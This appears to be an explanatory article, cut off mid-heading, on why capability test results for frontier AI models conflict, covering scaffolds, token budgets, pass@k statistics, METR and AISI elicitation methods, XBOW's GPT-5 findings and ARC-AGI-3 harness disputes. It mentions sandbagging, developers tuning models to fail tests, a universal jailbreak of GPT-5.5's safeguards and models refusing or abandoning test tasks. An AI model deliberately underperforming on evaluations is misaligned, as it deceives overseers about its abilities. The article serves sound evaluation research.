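# Conflicting and late-arriving results in tests of frontier AI capabilities

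## What a capability test measures and why two results can differ

A capability test measures what an AI model can do. Companies and governments run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, mostly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks, or act for long stretches outside human control. Decisions about release and safeguards depend partly on the results.

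Test results often disagree. Two evaluators can test the same model in the same month and publish very different scores. A model may also fail a task in the week of its release but do it easily six months later, because someone has since written better software around the model or let it run for longer.

Developers test their own models, usually with a team separate from the one that builds them. They also give access to outside evaluators, including the security company Irregular and the research nonprofit METR. Some governments have institutes that test models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a small division of the Commerce Department, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with a budget about an eighth the size of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are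 Reporting* (2026).

### Kinds of test

The cheapest kind of capability test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program or a second AI model can mark automatically. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one called DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI, which built it, keeps the questions private so that models aren't trained on them. The company has tested roughly 30 models, which get about half the questions right, and the best get about 67%. It is much less clear what these scores mean for a real attempt to make a poison, because a benchmark leaves out the laboratory, the materials and the person.

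In an agent task, the model has to act, so the evaluator gives it a scaffold, which is software that lets it type commands, read the output and continue for many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. A cyber range is a larger version in which the model must get through a whole simulated company network.

In expert red-teaming, specialists interact with the model directly. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two methods. The expert can walk through a scenario whose steps are known beforehand, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This goes deeper than any automated test, but it takes so much of the experts' time that AISI usually tried each scenario only once, which isn't enough to tell a typical result from a fluke.

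An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. The organisers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well they do on a safe task that resembles part of a dangerous project. These trials are the most direct evidence on misuse, but they can overstate or understate the risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, notes that the organisers give participants a lab, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. A small trial can also miss an effect that a larger one would detect.

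Because the cost rises so steeply, AISI planned to start with automated tests and bring in experts when the results were worrying or surprising. It acknowledged that how often cheaper tests miss what more expensive ones would catch was an open question.

### Capability thresholds

Developers and regulators use test scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they have tied in advance to extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. According to OpenAI's August 2026 account, a model reaches it if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

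No evaluator can run that test, because it would mean attacking many critical systems for real. People instead have to judge whether success on stand-ins demonstrates the capability described. OpenAI's early assessment was that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had reached the Critical level. That is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached it, but it may be enough for a company deciding how strict a model's safeguards should be.

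Showing that a model is below a capability threshold is much harder than showing that it has reached one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a model that completes a task has at least that much ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better set-up. Developers may therefore keep a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold to leave room for later gains.

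### The parts of a protocol

A score never belongs to a model alone. It belongs to a model together with a protocol, meaning everything the evaluator fixes for the test. *CreditAudit* (2026) writes this as a formula:

c(x, y; π) = E[h(r, y)]

Here x is the task, y is the right answer, and π is the protocol. The model produces a response r, the function h scores r between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the responses the model might have produced. Changing π can change the expected score even if the model stays the same.

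AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a good example because nearly every part of its protocol affects how to interpret the results. The test is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and the goal is to recover the scrambled form (the "hash") of one administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

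One reason two results can differ is that the evaluator received different checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The difference between versions can be large. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished an earlier AISI range in 3 of 10 attempts with one checkpoint and in 6 of 10 with a newer one.

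AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public gets them. With safeguards on, a test measures ability and refusal together. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The model that is better at hacking could therefore easily score lower than the other on a test with safeguards on.

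The scaffold can matter more than anything else on the list. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a better scaffold, built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt.

Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and a token budget caps how many the model may use before the evaluator stops the run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 50 million would have cut off at least half of those runs. Extra budget does not always help much, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of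 expert-level mathematics problems, from 1 million tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points, with wide variation between models. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

Two results can differ because of the feedback models receive during the test, which is easy to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and told them either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points with the feedback and 9.3 without. Which condition is realistic depends on the use. Immediate feedback is realistic for a burglar trying a key in a lock, but not for a patient asking for a diagnosis, who can't tell at once whether the answer is right.

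Results also depend on the scoring rule. If a model submits several answers, the evaluator can credit the first, the last or the best. McFadyen and colleagues credited the best in their main analysis. When they counted only the first or last answer instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on the medical one, where models would reach a good answer and then make it worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that identical text can also get different marks depending on which program extracts the final answer from a long response. These effects are often modest. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a re-run of 11 models on questions about Indian financial regulation, with a matched limit on answer length. Ten of the models' scores moved by at most 4.2 points. The eleventh moved by 10.6, and the paper does not settle on a reason.

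The last source of difference is the task set. McFadyen and colleagues used 12 FrontierMath problems and no more than 100 tasks from any benchmark, so they warn against comparing their scores with published ones. A broad label such as "cyber" can also hide a lot of variation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evading detection. A task may also not run as designed. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, which AISI had not intended, though the models had no login credentials.

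### One attempt and many

The number of attempts deserves some arithmetic. Success on one attempt, often written pass@1, is the chance that a single run solves the task. Success in at least one of k attempts, written pass@k, is the chance that k runs contain one or more solutions. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a hypothetical task on 20% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 36% in two independent attempts, about 67% in five (1 − 0.8⁵), and about 89% in ten. One evaluator could therefore report 20% and another 67% after observing the same behaviour.

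McFadyen and colleagues used a stricter rule to screen out lucky single successes, counting a task as "unlocked" only if at least two of five runs solved it. The invented task would meet this rule about 26% of the time, and all five runs would fail about a third of the time. Two careful teams using identical protocols can therefore disagree by chance.

The formula can fail when the 20% is an average over a benchmark. Suppose the model always solves twenty of a hundred tasks and never solves the other eighty. Five attempts then leave it at 20%. The figure climbs to 67% only if the model has a one-in-five chance on every task, and the average alone doesn't show which case applies. Extra attempts also help less when it is hard to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A hacker knows when they have got into a system, so many attempts help nearly as much as the formula predicts (GPT-4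 Turbo's score rose from 71% to 100% with several tries). Someone who gets five different answers to a chemistry question may be no better off than with one.

### The calendar of an assessment

Developers start testing a model during training, when they track simple benchmarks for unexpected jumps and examine more closely any model that shows one. Slower tests come closer to release. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take a few days and that tests for specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full red-teaming or an uplift trial can take AISI several weeks.

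Outside evaluators often have less time than that. AISI had its pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Diario TI, *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*). OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published on 1 December. Sometimes evaluators get no access at all. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Britain's AI minister said in October that AISI would keep its early access to frontier models after a White House hold (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The American framework for testing models' hacking powers is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CAISSI has also stopped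 publishing its research, so the public has one fewer result to compare.

The safety decision comes partway through this process, and there can be more than one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, use by its own staff, and use by outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

Testing continues after release. AISI's early plan was to retest a model when its developer adds something substantial, such as web search or a way for users to train the model further, and when outsiders publish new agent software or a new way around the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time, because better prompts and tools may, months later, bring out abilities that were out of reach at launch.

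### Two problems and four views

When results conflict at the same time, evaluators have to find out which part of the protocol differed or whether one of the results is wrong. A score can be too low because a tool broke or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A score can also be too high. AISI warns that tuning a set-up on the same tasks used for the final score will inflate it, and METR makes a similar point about evaluators who excuse a real failure as a technical problem.

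Results that arrive after a decision raise a different difficulty, because someone has already acted on the earlier ones. Irregular's September assessment of GPT-6 Astra found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into its hardened network in every completed run. The tests differed, and the router fault had helped, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. But anyone who had read the September finding as a limit on the model would have had to reconsider. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI presented its own numbers as a minimum. OpenAI had less to revise, since it already classed Astra at the Critical level.

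Views differ on which result should count. One view is that it should be the best result that serious elicitation (the work of getting a model to show what it can do) can produce, since a determined attacker will not stop at the default settings. Another is that evaluators should compare models under one fixed protocol, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a more diligent tester. McFadyen and colleagues would report capability as a curve over computing budget instead of a single score. Others would give evidence from real work and from trials with people more weight than benchmarks.

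## The view that the best result from serious elicitation should count

The main argument for letting the highest valid score count when results conflict is that a success proves the model has the ability, even if other attempts fail. If one team gets a model to break into a test server and another team doesn't, the model can break into the server.

A failure may come from any part of the protocol or from bad luck, whereas a genuine success shows that the model has the capability. Successes can be false too, for instance if the answer leaked into the training data, so somebody has to check them first. Failures elsewhere can't overturn a success that has passed that check.

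A formula makes this more exact. Let E be all the set-ups that a realistic user or attacker could put around the model, and let S(e) be the model's expected score on some set of tasks with set-up e. The capability that matters for misuse is then

C = max S(e), taken over every e in E

No evaluator can try every set-up in E, but the expected score of any set-up they do try is at most C, so each test gives a lower bound on C. If two evaluators find expected scores of 30% and 60% on the same tasks, C is at least 60%. Averaging them would give 45%, which is lower than the score one evaluator has already found. This reasoning applies only to expected scores, and an evaluator who picks the best of many noisy runs will tend to get too high a figure.

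### METR's guidelines

In March 2024, METR set out a method for finding that best result, in guidelines written mainly for tests of whether a model can act on its own. The method was meant to let evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work, without doing all of that work first.

METR gives three reasons for not testing a model just as it comes. Somebody who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has published, can train it further. Even if no outsider obtains the model itself, many users will try different prompts and tools on it. And a developer could tweak a model so that it fails the tasks in a test but keeps most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

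To keep tuning from inflating the score, the evaluator needs a development suite of tasks for tuning and a separate test suite for scoring.

The evaluator first prepares the model by training it to follow instructions and use tools, if it can't already, and by giving it a command line, room to reason before acting, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator continues with the best-performing one. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics such as following a tool's format has probably not had enough preparation.

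The evaluator then runs the model on the development suite, reads the failures and sorts them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds, in which case a little fine-tuning would probably remove the refusals. Submitting an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left is also a spurious failure, because a reminder in the scaffold might prevent it. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also has a category called "tradeoffs" for failures whose fix would help on one task and hurt on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks.

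Sorting failures into real and spurious takes judgement, but METR offers some tests. Bugs always count as spurious. A model's bad habit counts as spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, training could probably remove a model's habit of always underestimating how hard tasks are. If the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need, the weakness is more likely to be real.

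After sorting the failures, the evaluator fixes what can be fixed and reruns the development suite. The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing.

The evaluator runs the model on the test suite only after that. If a spurious failure occurs there, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures, and the evaluator may try to fix them on the development suite but not on the test suite.

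If scores are much higher on the development suite than on the test suite, the set-up may fit only the practice tasks. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Wild variation between runs of the same task is also suspicious, and METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. Somebody has to read every run that fell short of the top score and write down why it did. Researchers must not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total, and METR treats a significant drop in the score after exclusions and reruns as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

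When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using them, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. It also acknowledged that the method takes a lot of labour.

### GPT-4o and o1-preview

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, later in 2024, is a good test of how much the sorting matters. METR gave the model a simple scaffold and ran it ten times on each of 77 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from a few minutes to many hours. GPT-4o scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about the same as people given 30 minutes per task, though the error bars on that comparison were large.

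Trained annotators then reviewed 152 failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each. METR judged 78 of these mistakes (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) tradeoffs. The most common type, at 28%, was bad reasoning. In another 12%, the agent submitted an answer long before it had enough information or had used up its tokens.

Labeling a failure "easily fixable" is a prediction, so METR tried fixing some of the failures. It chose ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model generate several possible next actions, and continued with the first one that didn't make the same mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent kept repeating the same action until it ran out of tokens.

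This is decent evidence that the original score was too low. A person did the patching, but a scaffold could plausibly have done much of it, because the weaker GPT-4 Turbo recognised this kind of unsupported jump in all 20 cases METR tried. If patching turned 40% of all 78 spurious failures into successes, that would be about 31 runs, or a fifth of all failures. I wouldn't rely on that figure, since ten runs is a tiny sample and METR picked a type of mistake that looked easy to fix.

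The same experiment is also evidence against one option in METR's guidelines, counting such runs as successes. An evaluator who did this for those ten runs without rerunning them would have been wrong about six. Removing one obstacle often just lets the model reach the next one. Rerunning is slower, but it tests whether the model can succeed instead of assuming that it can.

METR had less time with o1-preview, OpenAI's first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. It had access for about ten days, but estimated that a small, experienced team would need up to a month to follow its guidelines. METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on two sets of tasks, one for acting autonomously and one for doing AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated.

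METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, even though that result alone suggests that little had changed. It had seen strong reasoning and planning in the transcripts, and a few days' work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

I find this more persuasive than the scores. If performance is still climbing when the access period ends, the last measurement mostly reflects the deadline. If METR had spent the last few days trying to improve the scaffold and performance hadn't risen, that would have been some evidence, though not proof, that the models had reached their limit.

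A failure that looks fixable may not be. METR uses "spurious" broadly, and one of its evaluators estimated from experience with earlier models that a small amount of effort fixes about half of the failures with that label. That is close to the four in ten from the GPT-4o experiment. A high share of spurious failures is therefore a good reason to distrust a low score, but it doesn't establish how high the true score is.

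### AISI's protocol and its transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute found that every team elicited in its own way, so in July 2025 it described a common checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers have to set a baseline, decide beforehand what kind of analysis they will do, run a small pilot, and keep test answers from leaking into the tuning. They also find and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques until these stop helping.

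AISI puts effort into elicitation because the gains can be large. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. If the same is true for a dangerous skill, a careless test could make a model look like one from a much earlier stage of development.

AISI asks its researchers to report both the techniques that worked and the ones that didn't. This saves colleagues from repeating failed techniques and helps in interpreting the final score. A result of 40% is better evidence of the model's capability if the team tried fifteen reasonable changes and none of them helped than if it tried one prompt and stopped.

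A checklist doesn't guarantee a clean test, and in October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of problems in some of its own tests. It had run nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks, ten times each, for a total of 6,390 attempts. Each attempt produced a transcript, a log of everything the model wrote and every tool it used. The overall scores looked sensible, with newer models solving more tasks and the newest from each developer solving 55% of them at least once.

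The transcripts showed that in about 30% of attempts by a model that AISI calls B4, nearly everything the model wrote was some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered this in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times over 710 attempts. The scoring program recorded these attempts as failures, just like attempts where the model had tried hard and got stuck. A newer model from the same developer, B5, used a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

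Because the model gets ten tries at each task, the effect of these refusals depends on whether they were random. If B4 had refused at random 30% of the time, its chance of refusing all ten attempts at a given task would have been 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. It would have had around seven proper attempts at nearly every task, and its score would have dropped only a little. If it refused the same tasks every time, nobody had tested it on those tasks. AISI's evidence leans towards the second, worse case. On seven of ten tasks that no model had solved, B4 barely used the two tools it would have needed to write and run code.

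Other models gave up by replying without a tool call. B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold expected one almost every time. On the ten unsolved tasks that AISI scanned, between 20% and 60% of their messages said that the task was impossible, asked for more information, or told the user what to do next. Whenever a message had no tool call, the scaffold prompted the model to carry on, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's memory. Some models hardly reasoned at all, even though AISI had set their reasoning mode to "high".

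None of this shows how many more tasks the models would have solved in a better set-up. AISI didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests, so it could only say that B4 in particular might have done much better. A model that declares a task impossible may also be right that it can't do it. Some of the counts were also rough, because AISI had another AI model label messages one at a time and only spot-checked the labels.

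The study does show that a fault can affect a third of a model's attempts without being visible in a table of scores. AISI now recommends that evaluators search their own transcripts for evidence that the test worked and publish the results of those checks. Those results may be the most useful thing to request when comparing two conflicting scores. A failure deserves much more weight if a transcript shows competent, persistent work than if there is no transcript.

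### Red teams and the meaning of sixty failures

Red teams often disagree because their results depend heavily on who is on the team. One specialist may know a trick that another has never seen. When one team gets past the defenses and another doesn't, the success shows that a way past them exists. The failures still help estimate how many attackers would find it. If one team in eleven succeeds, that is some evidence that most attackers would not, provided that attackers resemble the teams and the successful team keeps its method secret.

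A success can go out of date when someone can change the system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how, in 2026, AISI's experts tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. They found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. This was enough to show that the safeguards could fail completely, however many other attacks they had stopped. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Neither the jailbreak nor the update itself shows whether the new safeguards are effective.

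Failures can support an upper bound, but the bound is weaker than people tend to expect. Suppose that a team makes 60 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of seeing 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. To get the usual 95% upper bound, find the p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

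After 60 straight failures, the model might still succeed on nearly 5% of attempts. For any reasonably large number n of straight failures, this upper limit is about 3/n.

An upper bound of 5% still leaves room for attackers to succeed by trying repeatedly. Even if the true rate were only 1%, a team would see 60 failures in a row more than half the time, while someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, a team needs about 300 straight failures, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. Few red teams can get that many attempts from human experts.

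The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and of the same kind as the ones the team wants to draw conclusions about. If the 60 attempts are six ideas tried ten times each, and an idea either works or doesn't, the team has only six observations, and the upper bound rises to about 39%. If the model refused every time, the results don't measure how often it would succeed if it complied. The bound also doesn't cover attempts with a different scaffold or a cleverer attacker, because those are different kinds of attempt.

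METR (2024) deals with part of this in the example protocol that accompanies its guidelines. If a developer's safety case needs 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one round of tests, the developer should run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. METR adds that repeated rounds need a statistical correction, because someone who keeps testing until the numbers look good will sometimes stop on a lucky round. Repeating the tests with this correction addresses chance error, but not a set-up that is wrong in the same way every time.

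### GPT-5 and XBOW

A public disagreement of this kind followed the release of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is dated 7 August. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) published *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. They work for XBOW, which makes software that uses AI models to look for security holes in its customers' systems. They wrote that OpenAI had found GPT-5 about as capable at hacking as its predecessors, and that they saw the same when they used the model by itself. But they reported that inside XBOW's platform it found far more exploits and doubled their agent's performance.

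Kellogg's *GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)* (2025) describes XBOW's chart of results on its internal benchmark, with GPT-5 at about 85% and the next-best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.1, at just under 60%. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports a much lower figure from OpenAI for GPT-5, 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise that August. The tasks were different, so the gap between GPT-5's two scores does not measure under-elicitation.

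XBOW's result also warrants caution because XBOW sells the platform it credits with the improvement and used its own private benchmark. The gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 on the chart is also well short of a doubling, so the headline must be based on some other comparison.

Still, I think the finding matters. A good scaffold can be expected to raise a model's score, but if XBOW kept its platform roughly the same from one model to the next, the scaffold also revealed a difference between GPT-5 and earlier models that hardly showed without it. A weak set-up can hide such a difference, just as an exam can't identify the better students if everyone gets stuck on the first page. A developer who uses such a test to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards could wrongly conclude that it is no riskier than the last one.

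On the view that the best result should count, XBOW's finding should take priority if it holds up, since a well-funded attacker could build something similar. OpenAI's finding would still be the better guide to what a casual user could do with the model alone.

### No search is ever complete

The obvious objection is that nobody can find the best result, because there are too many prompts, tools and combinations of them to try, and somebody may invent a better scaffold next month. An evaluator who had to find the maximum before reporting anything would never finish. But if evaluators may stop earlier, "the best result from serious elicitation" means only the best result that a particular team happened to find.

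METR responds by asking for less than the maximum. Evaluators only have to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. They don't have to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and get a big improvement from one of them within a week. A team can finish checking the declaration because it covers only existing knowledge. Other people can check it too, and METR suggests having a second team try to beat the score afterwards.

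This is a good reply to the charge that the search never ends, but it depends on what counts as "easy". METR wrote in its GPT-4o report that it knew of no simple change (one taking a few hours) that would substantially improve performance, but it also judged half of the failures easily fixable. Both statements can be true if the fixes would take days or weeks, but a reader who saw only the first would probably be too confident in the score.

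A further reply is to give evaluators advantages that attackers won't have. They might get a version of the model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it, or help from the people who built it. If a skilled team fails with all of that, a weaker team is less likely to succeed without it. I think this is the best practical answer for models that stay on a developer's servers. It is much less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because attackers can fine-tune it too and have years to do so.

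The size of the search should also depend on which attackers the evaluator is worried about. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can pay for. A score that took ten engineers and a large computing budget is strong evidence of what a hostile state could do with the model, but weak evidence of what a teenager could do. An evaluator could therefore report more than one "best" result for the same model, each with the kind of attacker it applies to.

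Elicitation can also make a model seem more capable than it is. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor elicitation can lead a team to underestimate a model's ability by missing what it can do, or to overestimate it by fitting the set-up too closely to the test. The guidance therefore asks evaluators who adjust their set-up as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Another team can then see whether the last few changes were still bringing large gains or had stopped making a difference.

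## The view that results should be compared under one fixed protocol

Looking for each model's best result makes it hard to compare models. Suppose one team builds scaffold a around model A and gets 60%, while another team builds scaffold b around model B and gets 45%. A may be the better model, or the first team may just be better at building scaffolds. If S(A, a) is the score of model A with scaffold a, the gap can be split like this:

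S(A, a) − S(B, b) = [S(A, a) − S(B, a)] + [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

The difference S(A, a) − S(B, a) compares the models with the same scaffold, and S(B, a) − S(B, b) compares the scaffolds with the same model. The two published scores aren't enough to calculate either difference, because neither team ran model B with scaffold a.

The obvious solution is to run every model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, token budget and scoring rule. Developers need this kind of comparison to tell whether a new model is ahead of the last one, and governments need it to rank models from several companies.

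A fixed scaffold also limits how much of the score comes from human ingenuity. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests, hired researchers to build scaffolds (which it calls harnesses) for three of its puzzle games, then tried them on others. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that one scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% shows that the model could play that game when somebody supplied the right strategy, but it is useless for comparing Opus 4.6 with a model that got no such help.

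### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is the clearest recent case of two valid scores for one model. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal of each game without instructions. Each game has several levels, and the score for completing a level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model used. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the person gets 1% for that level. A cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the person, and later levels count for more.

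The official set-up gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. In the spring of 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI objected that the set-up was holding the model back.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the benchmark's official software. The software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products summarise old messages instead of deleting them, which OpenAI calls compaction. With retained reasoning and compaction both turned on, Sol's score on the public practice games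 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its objection to the fixed-protocol view is serious. Identical software doesn't give every model equal conditions. If one model has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning and another hasn't, deleting that reasoning lowers the first model's score more.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

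When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, which outsiders cannot practise on (costs are to the nearest $100):

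| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but at every level the Provider Adapter run was cheaper and scored more than 35 points higher. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so it can't directly measure how much scores vary by luck. Luck is a very poor explanation for six gaps of that size in the same direction, though it is a more plausible one for small differences, such as the one between 98.4% and 99.9%.

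Some of the gap between the harnesses could also come from wasted moves rather than failed games. The formula squares the ratio of moves, so a model that finished every level but needed 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 62.7%, as Astra did.

Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other models, since they all used the same minimal interface. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a customer can get.

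Many people mixed up results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread widely next to Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The formula above splits the 92-point gap into 55 points between the two models on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, and 37 points from changing Astra's harness.

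ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from the Provider Adapter harness. That harness may well be the fairer choice for this comparison, since the human test-takers kept their memories between moves.

Better harnesses can also hide differences between models. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from an official score of 30.2%. If each model had its best harness, Opus 5 and Astra would look about equal because both would reach the top of the scale. By contrast, a weak harness may have hidden GPT-5's advantage over older models before XBOW tested it.

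### Whether two results differ at all

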